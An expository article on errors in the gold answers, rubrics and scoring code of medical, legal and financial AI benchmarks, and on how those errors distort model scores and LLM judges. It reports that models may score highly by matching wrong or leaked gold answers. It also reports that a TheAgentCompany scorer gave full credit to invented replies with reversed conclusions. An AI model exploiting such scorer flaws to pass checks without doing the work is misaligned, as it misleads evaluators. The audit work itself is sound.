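*Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012) traces the method to counts of fish in the 1890s and waterfowl in 1930. Researchers caught and marked some animals, then used the share of marked animals in a later catch to estimate the whole population. Software engineers have long used the method to estimate the defects left after an inspection. The estimate is rough when the counts are as small as these. An overlap of 8 instead of 6 would give a total of 15, and an overlap of 4 would give 30. If the two auditors find exactly the same errors, the formula gives zero remaining errors, and if they have none in common, it gives an infinite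 total. Chapman's estimator, which adds 1 to each count, avoids the infinite total and gives 19.4 here.

False alarms raise the estimate because the other auditor is unlikely to make the same mistake. If 3 of A's 12 finds were false alarms that B did not share, the corrected total would be 9 × 10 / 6 = 15. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes a similar problem in ecology, where errors in reading genetic samples create "ghost" animals that nobody catches again. Someone should therefore confirm each reported error before the formula is applied.

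Shared blind spots have the opposite effect and are probably the bigger danger for gold answers. Take the earlier two-reviewer example, with equal numbers of easy and hard errors and detection rates of 95% and 45%. Out of 100 errors, each auditor will find about 70, including 55 that both find. The formula gives a total of 89 errors, with about 4 unseen, but the actual number unseen is 15. The same problem affects counts of disease cases from overlapping registers. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three sources, because with only two, researchers cannot tell whether the sources depend on each other. A benchmark organizer could add a third auditor with different training or a different method.

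Some published reviews give enough detail to try the calculation. In FinReasoning, one expert rejected 321 items and the other rejected 419, including 282 that both rejected. These counts give an estimate of 477 invalid items, 19 more than the 458 that at least one expert rejected. Those 19 would be 0.4% of the items that both experts passed. But the estimate assumes that every rejection was justified and that the experts did not tend to miss the same errors, so it is a reason for mild optimism, not a measured error rate.

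### An audit of financial reports in three languages

One of the most fully reported audits of a financial benchmark is in Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Recognition Is Not Grounding*. They built MultiFinGround from the 2025 annual reports of 90 companies, in English, French and Greek. European companies attach machine-readable tags to the numbers in their reports to show which accounting concept each one represents, such as revenue or profit. A program turned these tags into gold answers for four tasks:

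- picking out the financial values in a passage or table and classifying them
- naming the concept that a group of marked numbers share, from four options
- finding every number that represents a given concept
- finding the one excerpt of four whose numbers represent a different concept

Two experts independently reviewed a stratified 10% sample. Stratified means that the items were first divided into groups, for example by language and format, and the sample drew on each group. Both experts had an accounting qualification, at least five years' experience with international accounting standards and professional-level French and Greek. They discussed their disagreements and made joint final decisions:

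| | Financial values | Shared concept | Every matching number | Odd excerpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items reviewed | 131 | 52 | 52 | 53 |
| Kappa before discussion | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Parts corrected | 1.3% of numbers | 12.8% of wrong options | 2.1% of numbers | 3.8% of excerpts |
| Items with a correction | 14.5% | 28.8% | 15.4% | 5.7% |
| Largest change in a score | 0.6 points | 1.2 points | 1.4 points | 0.9 points |

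On the first task, the experts corrected 1.3% of the numbers but 14.5% of the items, because each item contains about 32 numbers. Which figure matters depends on the scoring. For a score that pools all the numbers, the 1.3% matters. On the third task, one of the published scores counts an item as right only if the model selects exactly the right set of numbers. One wrong label can make the result for the whole item wrong, so the 15.4% is more relevant to that score.

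The errors in these results cluster. Roughly 55 wrong numbers fell in 19 items, or about 3 in each. If the 1.3% had been spread at random, about a third of the items on the first task would have had at least one. Qian and colleagues allow for this clustering by resampling whole items to calculate their interval, which runs from 0.8% to 1.9%. Treating the 4,213 numbers as independent would have given a falsely narrow interval of 1.0% to 1.6%.

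The 12.8% consists of wrong options that the experts replaced, more than half of them because they were too easy to rule out. Only 5.1% of the options were ambiguous, meaning they could also have been correct, so most of the 12.8% is no cause for alarm.

The small changes in scores are also reassuring. Qian and colleagues scored eight leading models on the audited items using both the original and the corrected labels, and no score changed by more than 1.4 points. They rightly say that this comparison measures how much the errors they found affect scores, and does not prove that the remaining labels are correct.

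The corrections apply only to the audited sample, and the other 90% of items keep their automatic labels. The first task has 1,176 unreviewed items, of which about 170 probably contain at least one error (the sample is consistent with about 110 to 250). Correcting a 10% sample removes only about a tenth of the errors, so an organizer who wants a cleaner benchmark has to use the audit to find what caused the errors and then look for the same cause in the other items.

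The true rates may also be higher than the audit suggests. The experts saw the company's tag for each number, and although they were instructed not to simply accept it, a proposed answer tends to influence reviewers. They spent about 4 minutes on each item, or roughly 10 seconds for each number, option or excerpt. That may be enough for a table where a whole row has the same concept, but it leaves little time to look up a definition. The experts are also co-authors of the paper, and the audit included no planted errors to show how many mistakes they missed.

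### Audits that start from suspicious items

If only a few gold answers are wrong, a random audit mostly confirms correct ones. A targeted audit ranks items by how suspicious they look and sends the highest-ranked ones to experts. For instance, physicians who audited MedCalc-Bench concentrated on items that automated checks had flagged.

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, rank questions by the pattern of models' right and wrong answers. If a benchmark's average score reflects one underlying ability, models that do well on the other questions should also tend to do well on any given question. When stronger models get a question wrong and weaker ones get it right, the gold answer may be wrong. For each question, the method averages the correlations between models' results on that question and their results on each of the others, then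 lists the questions with the lowest averages first. Truong and colleagues recommend using results from 60 to 80 models made by at least ten organizations.

They applied this to nine benchmarks, and experts examined the 50 most suspicious questions in each. Two licensed medical professionals reviewed the three medical sets. One gold answer in these sets was that blood lactate falls during intense exercise, when it actually rises. Other questions asked for the "second most common" condition without naming a country or a year. In the benchmark where the method worked best, 42 of the 50 questions (84%) had a real flaw.

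The method chose those 50 questions because they were likely to be wrong, so the 84% measures how often its choices were flawed, not how common flaws are across the benchmark. If the benchmark had 1,000 questions, finding 42 flawed ones would prove only that at least 4.2% were flawed. The other 950 could include almost no flawed questions or several hundred. For this reason, Klie and colleagues advise against estimating error rates from automatic error detection.

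The hit rate also includes flaws unrelated to the gold answer. Truong and colleagues count ambiguous questions, wrong gold answers and faulty grading, such as a program that accepts "$7" but rejects "$7.00". In a separate check of the first 100 questions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they found about 30 flawed questions. Of these, 28 had grading faults and only about one had a wrong gold answer. Correcting the grading program would fix most of these flaws without an expert.

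A targeted audit can also miss whole groups of errors. Truong and colleagues tested three versions of their method on GSM8K, where earlier researchers had marked 88 of 997 questions as invalid, and no version found them all. Even with a perfect ranking, the top 50 questions could include at most 50 of the 88. If nearly all models share the misconception behind a wrong gold answer, their responses will look normal and the question will stay near the bottom of the ranking.

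An organizer can get both benefits by checking all the flagged items and a random sample of the rest. Suppose that experts confirm 42 flaws among 50 flagged items in a benchmark of 1,000, then find 4 more in a random sample of 100 from the other 950. The 4% rate implies about 38 flaws among the unflagged items, for a total of 80, or 8% of the benchmark. The 95% interval for that share is about 5% to 14%, and all of the uncertainty comes from the random sample.

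## What later audits found in medical, legal and financial benchmarks

Auditors of medical, legal and financial benchmarks have found wrong gold answers, rubric criteria that contradict each other and scoring programs that reject correct responses. Human reviewers had missed some of these errors. Others were in labels that no expert had checked, or in code that reviewers had no reason to open. More careful expert review would have prevented only some of the errors, so an organizer needs to know whether reviewers missed an error or never saw it.

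### Medical scores in MedCalc-Bench

In MedCalc-Bench, a model reads a patient's case and calculates one of 55 medical scores or measurements, such as a stroke-risk score or the rate at which the kidneys clear waste. To create the benchmark, GPT-3.5 matched cases with suitable questions, GPT-4 picked out the relevant facts, and a script for each calculation used those facts to compute the gold answer. The benchmark's developers also reviewed the 1,047 test items by hand.

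Ye and colleagues audited the test items in three steps:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, examined each gold answer along with the facts and formula behind it. It did this five times per item, and at least four of the five runs objected to 279 answers (26.6%).
2. Gemini worked out every answer again, this time without seeing the original. Its five runs agreed closely enough to give a new answer for 887 items. On 220 of these, the new answer differed from the original by more than 5%. On another 66, Gemini concluded that the question could not be answered from the case. Together these make 286 disputed items, or 27.3% of the test set.
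3. Three physicians on the research team worked out the answers to 50 disputed items, in most cases without seeing either existing answer. Gemini's answers matched theirs on 37 items (74%) and the original gold answers on 10 (20%).

Ye and colleagues conclude that at least 27% of the test labels are probably wrong or impossible to compute. The figure is plausible, but "at least" is too strong because the estimate rests mainly on one model's calculations. The similar totals from the first two steps add little support, since Gemini carried out both and could have made the same mistakes twice.

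Ye and colleagues picked the 50 items from those with the largest disagreements, so the 20% does not measure the accuracy of the original labels across the whole benchmark. Only one physician saw each item, so it is unknown how often a second would have agreed. The physicians contradicted the gold answers for 40 of the 50 items, which is 3.8% of all 1,047. If the same four-fifths of all 286 disputed labels were wrong, the total would be about 229, or 22% of the benchmark.

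The true figure could be lower than 22%, because smaller disagreements may more often be harmless. A stroke-risk score of 4 instead of 5 was enough to put an item among the 286, but the comparison with the physicians counted low whole-number scores as matching if they were within one point. The true figure could also be higher, because Gemini's runs failed to agree on 160 items, which are probably among the hardest, and Gemini may have repeated some of the original mistakes. According to Ye and colleagues, an earlier team had recommended removing 10.3% of the test items after a clinician review and treated the other labels as valid.

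The causes of the errors are clearer than how often they occur. In one item, GPT-4 seems to have confused haemoglobin with albumin and recorded a value that no living patient could have. In another, the script for the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness, counted one component twice. An error in a script affects every item with the same conditions.

Many of the disputed questions had no single right answer. A case might follow a patient for weeks with no indication of whether to calculate the score at admission, at the worst point or at discharge. For opioid doses, the answer depends on which guideline applies. Under older American guidance, 70 mg of methadone a day is equivalent to 840 mg of morphine (70 × 12), but under the current guidance it is equivalent to 329 mg (70 × 4.7). Ye and colleagues suggest keeping unanswerable questions and changing their gold answer to "unknown",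 which would test whether a model recognises that information is missing.

Four leading models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% on the 887 relabelled items with the original labels, and 16 to 23 percentage points higher with the new ones. Part of that gain may come from shared errors, because Gemini produced nearly all of the new labels and a model that makes the same mistakes as Gemini is marked correct.

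### Training a model on the wrong answers

Ye and colleagues also tested whether faulty gold answers harm a model trained on them. They trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the same 4,593 questions with the same settings. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct responses so that the model becomes more likely to produce them. One copy was rewarded for matching the original labels and the other for matching Gemini's.

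Before training, each copy of the model answered 28% of the 50 physician-checked questions correctly. Late in training, the copy trained on the original labels averaged 38.4%, and the copy trained on the better labels averaged 51.9%, 13.5 points higher. Both sets of labels improved accuracy, but the better set improved it more than twice as much.

The gap is larger than a developer should usually expect, because these 50 questions were ones where the two sets of labels disagreed most. The gap was 8.7 points on the 887 relabelled test items, but that comparison favours the copy trained on Gemini's labels, because those labels were also the answer key. It was about 1 point on three other medical test sets, two of which were revised versions of MedCalc-Bench.

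The published 95% interval of 10.6 to 16.6 points is also too narrow to rely on. It seems to reflect how much accuracy varied during training. On 50 questions, 13.5 points is about seven answers, so a different 50 could easily have produced a noticeably different gap. Each copy was also trained only once. Some of the improvement may come from learning when to decline to answer, because 5.7% of the new training labels were "unknown", which the original labels never rewarded. Still, the experiment supports the warning that a model can learn a benchmark's mistakes.

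### Automatic labels in ClinicalBench

The audits found the highest error rate in a benchmark where experts had not checked most of the gold answers. *ClinicalBench* (Stinard, 2026) describes 400 questions about the records of 43 hospital patients. The questions test whether a model notices that a patient denies a symptom, that a disease belongs to a relative or that a condition has ended. Software generated the gold answers, and the released version includes 54 corrections by a physician.

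Stinard, an emergency physician, built both the benchmark and the retrieval system it tests, then reviewed the gold answers to 120 of the questions. Of the ratings, 44% were "fully correct", 29.5% were "wrong" and 19.5% were "needs revision". The published defect rate of 56% includes every rating short of "fully correct", not just "wrong".

Two outside physicians who rated a smaller set found defects in 61% and 64% of cases. Their ratings are reassuring because Stinard had a personal stake in the benchmark, though one of the physicians had a previous relationship with Stinard. Stinard's 241 ratings cover only 120 gold answers, because each answer appeared twice, alongside responses from two systems. The 100 items that the outside physicians rated likewise cover only 50 questions. For 120 answers, the 95% interval around 56% is about 47% to 65%, and it would be wider after allowing for several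 questions about the same patient.

Stinard's ratings also underrepresent questions about denied symptoms and other negatives, which make up 110 of the benchmark's 400 questions but only 10 of the 241 ratings. Weighting each category by its size in the benchmark gives a defect rate of 54%, almost the same as the published figure. But more than a quarter of that estimate depends on those 10 ratings, half of which found a defect.

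A few systematic misreadings caused many of the errors. When a doctor writes "history of heart failure", the patient usually still has it, but the software treated the condition as resolved. Sixty-three percent of the gold answers about past conditions were defective. For questions about what had changed between hospital stays, the software mixed up drugs given in hospital with drugs prescribed at discharge, and none of the 31 ratings was fully correct. Stinard also found eight items in which the gold answer attributed a relative's disease, such as breast cancer, to the patient.

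Errors like these take little work to find. If half of the answers in a category are wrong, a physician who checks ten at random has a 99.9% chance of seeing at least one error. A short check before release would have exposed the faulty rule about "history of", and correcting that rule would have fixed many answers at once.

Models also lost points because of wrong gold answers. An automatic scorer was stricter than Stinard in 97 of 240 cases, and 63% of those disagreements came from a faulty gold answer.

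### Contradictory criteria written by physicians

Physicians wrote HealthBench's rubric criteria, but *JHealthBench-L*, which adapted 79 of the benchmark's conversations for Japan, found faults in them. A language model drafted the Japanese criteria, and the physicians who reviewed the edited versions flagged 67 items. About a third of the problems came from the original English criteria, about five from translation and about 18 from the language model's changes for Japan.

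One conversation is with a mother who has postpartum depression and asks when to take her medication. The rubric awards 7 points for suggesting that she split or skip a dose, but deducts 10 if the response recommends changing the dose schedule without first advising her to consult her psychiatrist. These criteria conflict because they came from several physicians and nobody reconciled them when they were combined.

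The other faults were of several kinds:

- A rubric about a patient with severe chest pain took away 8 points for telling the user to follow the emergency dispatcher's instructions and stay on the line, which is what a good response should do.
- A user asked whether an unknown herbal mix definitely cures migraines. One criterion gave 2 points for a short answer that it can.
- One criterion stopped in the middle of a sentence: "Uses heavily technical terms like."
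- A rubric about leg cramps awarded 9 points for advising the user to seek care if severe cramps persisted, and took away 9 for failing to do so. Leaving out that one piece of advice therefore cost 18 points.

A reviewer who judges criteria one at a time can miss the contradiction and the duplicate, since each criterion may look reasonable alone. Someone has to read the whole rubric and work out what the best possible response would score. A language model can help with part of this. The model that wrote the drafts found the reversed points in the migraine rubric and the unfinished sentence, but only the physicians found the clinically redundant criteria.

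These findings do not give an error rate for HealthBench. About 22 faults (a third of 67) among roughly 1,000 criteria is 2%, but the physicians were adapting the rubrics, not searching for every original mistake. The 79 conversations also came from a pool chosen to include many that needed changes for Japan. Eight of the 79 rubrics contain the same sentence, which rewards a response for having "no factually incorrect information". It is too broad to judge reliably because the grader would have to verify every statement in the response.

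### A missing zero in a tax program

If a program calculates the gold answers to tax questions, one omitted line can make many of them wrong, even though the tax form dictates each step. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) examines nine benchmarks in which a model applies written rules to a case, in areas such as tax, bankruptcy, immigration and office procedures.

The tax part of RuleArena gives a model a set of forms and asks how much a person owes or should get back. One instruction is to subtract the credits on line 21 from the tax on line 18 and enter zero if the result is negative. The program that produced the gold answers left out the zero:

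| Step | Released program | Following the form |
|---|---|---|
| Tax before credits (line 18) | $7,102 | $7,102 |
| Credits (line 21) | $8,192 | $8,192 |
| Tax after credits (line 22) | −$1,090 | $0 |
| Other taxes minus payments | $703 | $703 |
| Result | Refund of $387 | $703 owed |

A model that followed the form and answered $703 was marked wrong. Restoring the zero changed 27 of the 300 gold answers (9%). Xiao and Cai then rescored existing responses from three models, and each model gained 15 to 25 correct answers. Of the 61 responses that became correct, 48 explicitly applied the rule about zero, so most of the gain was not due to luck.

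Some of the 273 unchanged answers may still be wrong, because Xiao and Cai corrected only this step and the program relies on other doubtful assumptions, such as entering zero for a schedule that the case does not supply. Another part of RuleArena's code did apply the zero rule, so comparing the two programs would have exposed the error. Rerunning the faulty program would have produced the same wrong amount each time.

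The rules in RuleArena's airline questions allow a passenger some free bags but do not specify which ones. In one case, the total cost is $1,019 or $949 depending on that choice, and the gold answer is $949. A traveller would probably want the lower total, but the question should ask for it explicitly.

### A scorer that deletes decimal points

LegalBench is a widely used set of legal tasks. One of them, based on a collection of tax cases called SARA, asks for the amount of tax that a person owes. The scorer should accept any answer within about 10% of the gold answer, but it deletes decimal points before reading the number. For a gold answer of $259,487, it produces these results:

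| Model's answer | Number the scorer reads | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 259487 | 259,487 | Accepted |
| $259,487.13 | 25,948,713 | Rejected |
| $2,594.87 | 259,487 | Accepted |

The scorer thus rejects an answer that is 13 cents too high and accepts one that is a hundred times too small. It also rejects every response when the gold answer is zero. To avoid dividing by zero, it adds 0.1 to the gold answer, so a response must be between 0.09 and 0.11 to pass, but the scorer reads only whole numbers. This affects four of the 96 test questions.

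After Xiao and Cai corrected both faults, without changing any gold answers or responses, the number of accepted answers rose from 8 or 9 out of 96 to between 87 and 91, depending on the model. A user had publicly reported the decimal problem in September 2026, about three years after LegalBench appeared. It is unclear how many published scores came from the faulty code, because researchers often write their own scorers.

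A simple test is to submit the gold answers as responses. Here they would have scored 92 out of 96, which would have revealed the problem with zero. The test would have missed the decimal problem because the gold answers are whole dollars, so it should also include the gold answers in other formats, with cents, currency signs and commas, and a few clearly wrong answers.

Wrong answers that pass are harder to notice because no model developer complains about them. One task in TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of office work, requires an AI agent to tell each manager what some equipment costs and whether the budget covers it. Xiao and Cai submitted invented replies that gave the right totals but reversed the conclusions about the budgets, and the scorer gave the replies full credit.

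### Two errors that cancel

DeonticBench includes programs that work out each case's answer from the law. In one tax case, Alice supports her father, Bob, and the law allows a $2,000 exemption for the taxpayer and another $2,000 for each dependent. She should get $4,000 for herself and Bob. The program leaves out Alice's exemption and counts Bob's twice, which also comes to $4,000, so its answer matches the gold answer.

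Fixing only the double counting makes the result worse, because the exemption falls to $2,000 and the tax rises by $620, from $25,055.08 to $25,675.08. Until someone does this, a reviewer who compares final answers will see nothing wrong. The error matters even if nobody changes the program, because developers can use the program as a worked explanation or as training material.

Xiao and Cai found discrepancies in 20 of the 618 programs they screened, although the benchmark's scorer accepted the output of all 618. They did not show that any of the 20 gold answers was wrong. For most of the 20, the evidence is a mismatch between the law and the code that may not affect the released case.

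Faulty intermediate steps can also mislead the models being tested. OpenExempt is a set of bankruptcy questions about how much property a debtor can protect from creditors. One case involves a car worth $8,200. According to the benchmark's notes, the debtors can claim the relevant exemption twice, for up to $8,900 in total. The program for the intermediate step applied it only once, giving a maximum of $4,450, while the program for the final answer protected the full $8,200. Some questions give the model the intermediate amounts as steps already solved.

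Xiao and Cai tested the effect on 69 cases, after adding assumptions about ownership and changing the question so that each had one clear answer:

| Correct answers out of 69 | Haiku 5.5 | GPT6 Luna | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the released amounts | 50 | 66 | 65 |
| With recalculated amounts | 68 | 68 | 64 |
| With no amounts supplied | 69 | 69 | 69 |

All three models did best when they had to work out the intermediate amounts themselves. The released amounts lowered Haiku's score far more than the others'. Gemma did no better with recalculated amounts, perhaps because even correct maximums can mislead a model that treats them as all available to the debtor at once. Each model answered each version once, so differences of one or two answers mean little.

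### How far the policy audit reaches

Xiao and Cai relied on language models to help compare rules, cases and code, and no lawyer or tax specialist took part. The lack of an expert matters little for the decimal point or the missing zero, which anyone can confirm from the instructions, but it matters more when the meaning of a rule is in doubt. They left such cases unresolved, and also rejected some proposed corrections as false alarms. For example, one gold answer was that a person could ask for permission to appeal. The conditions attached to an appeal did not make that answer wrong, because the question was only about asking for permission.

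The auditors chose benchmarks whose code and data they could inspect, and in several they examined only selected cases. Their results therefore don't give a general error rate for legal benchmarks, but they do show that some checks need no legal knowledge. In PolicyGuardBench, which asks whether an agent broke a policy, the auditors looked for identical questions with opposite gold answers. The test set of the stricter version has 60 groups of such questions, containing 143 of its 11,545 items. A model that answers identical questions consistently will be marked wrong on at least 61 of these items. For example, if a question appears three times, with the gold answer "violation" twice and "no violation" once, the model will be marked wrong at least once. A person would still have to decide which of the conflicting labels are wrong.

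Anyone who read the question carefully could see other faults. In one ConditionalQA item, the question is who, other than a colleague or a trade union representative, can accompany a worker to a grievance meeting, but the gold answer includes both. A matching item has the same question without the exception, so someone may have written one answer for both items.

### Corrections to financial datasets

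The most useful counts in finance separate wrong answers from unclear questions. Tang, E and colleagues (2025), in *FinanceReasoning*, re-examined 1,330 questions from four public datasets and changed 208 of them, before adding 908 new ones:

| Dataset | Questions | Answers corrected | Questions clarified | Total changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeFinQA | 795 | 55 (6.9%) | 58 (7.3%) | 113 (14.2%) |
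| CodeTAT-QA | 288 | 19 (6.6%) | 9 (3.1%) | 28 (9.7%) |
| FinCode | 47 | 6 (12.8%) | 1 (2.1%) | 7 (14.9%) |
| FinanceMath | 200 | 15 (7.5%) | 45 (22.5%) | 60 (30.0%) |
| All four | 1,330 | 95 (7.1%) | 113 (8.5%) | 208 (15.6%) |

About 7% of the gold answers needed correcting, and the rate was similar in the three larger datasets. FinCode's rate was higher, but it reflects only six corrections. FinanceMath had an unusually high share of unclear questions, at nearly a quarter. Including these, about 30% of its questions had problems, but only about one in four of those had a wrong answer.

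CodeFinQA and CodeTAT-QA are adapted from FinQA and TAT-QA. Finance professionals wrote FinQA's questions, and two verifiers had to approve each TAT-QA item, so human checkers probably missed some of these errors. The 6.9% in CodeFinQA is slightly above the 3% to 5% of FinQA questions on which two professionals apparently agreed with each other but not with the gold answer. The comparison is loose because adapting FinQA may have introduced new errors.

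DeepSeek-V3's score on CodeFinQA rose from 61.8% to 85.4% after Tang and colleagues revised the dataset, a gain of about 188 correct answers. They changed only 113 questions, so at least 75 of the additional correct answers must be on questions they left alone. Corrections to wrong gold answers therefore can't explain the whole increase. Tang and colleagues also changed the scoring rules, and the same model can give different answers on a new run. On FinanceMath, where they changed the largest share of questions, the model gained only one point.

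### Exam questions without their exhibits

*FinExam-10K* describes a review of all 10,198 of its questions, which come from preparation material for the Chartered Financial Analyst and Financial Risk Manager qualifications. In the first stage, three outside reviewers checked and corrected the questions that suited their training. In the second stage, the lead curator reviewed every question again and ran automatic checks for duplicates and for gold answers that did not match any option.

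This is more thorough than checking a sample, but one person had to review more than 10,000 questions in the second stage. The main account of the review also omits how many gold answers changed, so readers cannot tell whether the source material was already accurate or the reviewers corrected many errors.

After both stages, 2,573 questions (25%) still lacked information needed to answer them. Exams often ask several questions about one case or table, and splitting them up had separated many from that material. The team restored it where they could and flagged the remaining questions. They kept these in the full set but based their main conclusions about reasoning on the other 7,625.

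Missing material made many questions look harder than they were. The team rated difficulty by how often 17 models answered correctly. Of the 1,437 questions rated hard, 1,065 (74%) lacked something the model needed, such as a table, compared with 17% of the others. The best model correctly answered 35% of all the hard questions and 55% of the complete ones. A reader who saw only the lower figure might mistake the effect of missing material for a lack of knowledge in the models.

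All 17 models failed the same 188 questions, but only 47 of those were complete. On complete hard questions, the models chose the same wrong option much more often than random guessing would produce. They may share a misconception, as the team suggests, or some of the gold answers may be wrong. Someone would have to work through the questions to tell, and the 47 complete ones that every model failed are obvious candidates for another expert check.

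### Which errors a better expert review would prevent

The published error rates are a poor basis for ranking the benchmarks or the three fields because they measure different things. Stinard's 56% includes answers that needed only revision. The 27% for MedCalc-Bench is mostly one model's disagreement with the original labels. RuleArena's 9% is the effect of a single fault, while the 7% in the financial datasets counts corrected answers of every kind. The audits are more useful for showing where each project should have checked for errors.

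| Fault | Who had checked it before release | A check that could have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| MedCalc-Bench's wrong scores | The benchmark's authors, by hand | A blind calculation from the patient's case |
| HealthBench's contradictory criteria | Physicians wrote them | One physician reading each rubric as a whole |
| Wrong answers in CodeFinQA and CodeTAT-QA | Finance professionals or verifiers, for the original datasets | A second calculation from the company's report |
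| ClinicalBench's misread records | Almost nobody, apart from the 54 corrections | A physician checking ten answers in each category |
| RuleArena's missing zero | Unknown | Working through a few tax forms by hand |
| LegalBench's deleted decimal points | Unknown, and outside a normal review of gold answers | Scoring known right and wrong answers in several formats |

Only the top three rows show failures of human checking, and even for those the evidence is incomplete. Ye and colleagues do not describe how MedCalc-Bench was manually reviewed, so we cannot tell whether the reviewers recalculated the scores or only looked them over.

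ClinicalBench had so little expert review that it is better evidence of what happens without such review than of how good the review is. On the LegalBench task, the scorer would fail most correct responses even if a panel of tax lawyers had made sure every gold answer was right. Organizers should therefore have a separate reviewer for the code, who needs to be a careful programmer more than a specialist in the field. RuleArena's program needed a reviewer with both skills, because only someone who compared the code with the tax form would have noticed the missing zero.

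## Reading scores and correcting a released benchmark

Some wrong gold answers remain even after a good review. They lower most models' scores but raise the score of a model that makes the same mistakes, so they can change which model ranks first.

### What wrong gold answers do to a score

Suppose that a share e of a benchmark's gold answers is wrong. If a model answers a share a of the sound items correctly and matches a wrong gold answer with probability m, then:

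observed accuracy = a(1 − e) + em

If 10% of a benchmark's gold answers are wrong (e = 10%), a model that gets 95% of the remaining items right scores 85.5%, and one that gets 90% of them right scores 81%, as long as neither matches any of the wrong gold answers. If the weaker model matches half of the wrong gold answers, it gains 5 points and scores 86%, above the stronger model.

A model may match a wrong gold answer because it makes the same mistake as the person who wrote it, because a related model drafted it, or because the gold answers leaked into the model's training data.

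If a share e of the gold answers is wrong, those items can add at most e to the gap between two models' scores, and only if one model matches all of the wrong answers and the other matches none. A lead larger than e means the leader did better on the sound items, though that difference could still be due to sampling error. A smaller lead may be real, but the scores alone are not enough to prove it.

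The formula also gives a range for a model's accuracy on sound items. For an observed score of 86%, the range is:

| Share of gold answers wrong | If the model matched all of them | If it matched none |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 85.7% | 87.8% |
| 5% | 85.3% | 90.5% |
| 10% | 84.4% | 95.6% |

The audit's estimate of e has a margin of error, so a cautious reader should use the upper end of its interval.

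Scores near 100% need the most care. If 5% of gold answers are wrong, a model can score above 95% only by matching some of them, so a rise from 95% to 97% could mean that it has learned the benchmark's errors. *JFinBench* (Sugiura, Makino and Ishida, 2026) tested models on 321 questions from Japanese accounting, tax and finance examinations. Claude Fable 5 scored 95.8% and GPT-6 Astra 93.6%, so an error rate of about 2% could in principle account for the gap. The overall score gives six examinations equal weight, so one wrong gold answer moves it by 0.7 points in the 24-question bookkeeping examination but by less than 0.2 in the 93-question accountancy examination. Sugiura and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, keeping only the hardest questions from future editions. That would spread out the models' scores, but it would also tend to raise the share of wrong gold answers.

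A medical benchmark called MedGUIDE shows how badly wrong gold answers can distort a ranking. Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, had experts compare its questions with current American cancer guidelines. The experts found that 92.2% of the liver cancer questions still agreed with the guidelines, but only 43.8% of the lung cancer questions did. Huang and colleagues also trained copies of a small model on current guidance, using a different question format for each:

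| Training format | Liver cancer | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 63.1% | 32.7% |
| Extended matching | 82.1% | 23.2% |
| Multiple select | 72.6% | 24.7% |
| Short answer | 67.9% | 26.8% |
| Fill in the blank | 66.4% | 28.7% |

Every trained copy improved on liver cancer and got worse on lung cancer, where the ranking of the four formats was the exact reverse of the liver cancer ranking. On lung cancer cases with up-to-date gold answers, all four copies scored higher than the original model, and extended matching was again the best format.

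Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85.1% on the same lung cancer questions. If it had matched only the gold answers that are still current, it would have scored at most 43.8%, so by the formula it must have matched at least 73% of the outdated ones. It may have learned the old guideline better than the new one or been trained on the answers, or the experts may have been too strict about what counted as outdated. In any case, the 85.1% is not evidence that the model can correctly answer questions about current lung cancer care.

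### When a language model does the grading

The formula assumes that the grader follows the gold answer. A program that compares two numbers does, but a language model used as a judge may grade by its own answer to the question instead.

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, measured how much a judge depends on the reference answer it receives. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with full worked answers, at about an hour each. Human experts then marked 1,200 model responses to these questions and to 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an older benchmark, MT-Bench. Five models judged the same responses. The table gives GPT-4o's agreement with the experts (kappa) when it graded one response at a time:

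| Reference given to GPT-4o | Questions it had answered correctly | Questions it had answered incorrectly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Its own answer | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| An expert's answer | 0.59 | 0.81 |

GPT-4o was a poor judge of answers to questions it could not answer itself. Giving it an expert's answer largely solved this problem, and it improved the other four judges too. These are old models, and a current one could answer more of the questions unaided. But specialists write benchmarks to include questions that current models get wrong, and a judge most needs a sound reference answer for those questions.

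The judges did worse with a wrong reference than with none. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the five judges' average kappa was 0.69 with expert references, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with references that people had deliberately made wrong. References that GPT-4o wrote and experts confirmed gave 0.61, which is not clearly different from 0.69. A model can therefore draft the reference if an expert actually checks it. Krumdick and colleagues reviewed the GPT-4 references supplied with the 40 MT-Bench questions and found that 15 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning.

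Judges sometimes disregarded a reference that was wrong. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones and checked whether 13 judges still followed the instruction to grade by the reference. When the replacement was plausible, GPT-4o's accuracy at this task fell by 8 to 22 points, depending on the dataset, while GPT-5's fell by at most 1.3. When the replacement was a random name or term of the same type, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by up to 49 points and GPT-5's by at most 2.8. More detailed instructions did not solve the problem.

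A model can lose a point because of a wrong gold answer under one judge but not under another. A judge that overrules gold answers when they seem wrong may also overrule a specialist who is right about a recent change in the law. It is safer to have the judge grade by the gold answer and separately flag possible errors for an expert to review. An organizer can test a judge by giving it some deliberately wrong gold answers and responses that match them. Changing the judge can change the scores even when nothing else has changed, so it should count as a new version of the benchmark.

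### Errors that a rubric does not anticipate

A rubric can be entirely correct and still give full marks to a dangerous response, because its criteria cover only what their writers thought of. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) took responses from OpenAI's o3 model to questions from three medical benchmarks, including HealthBench and HealthBench Professional, which have physician-written rubrics. A second model, which did not see the rubric, inserted one clinical error into a copy of each response. The same grader then scored both versions.

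On all three benchmarks, the most common result was a tie between the original and altered responses. In one example, the altered response recommended a hundred times the safe dose and got essentially the same score as the original. Farrow and colleagues calculated how often the original scored higher on the rubric, counting a tie as half, so 50% is chance level. The original won about 60% of the time on HealthBench and close to 50% on HealthBench Professional, which has about 2 criteria per question compared with HealthBench's 11.

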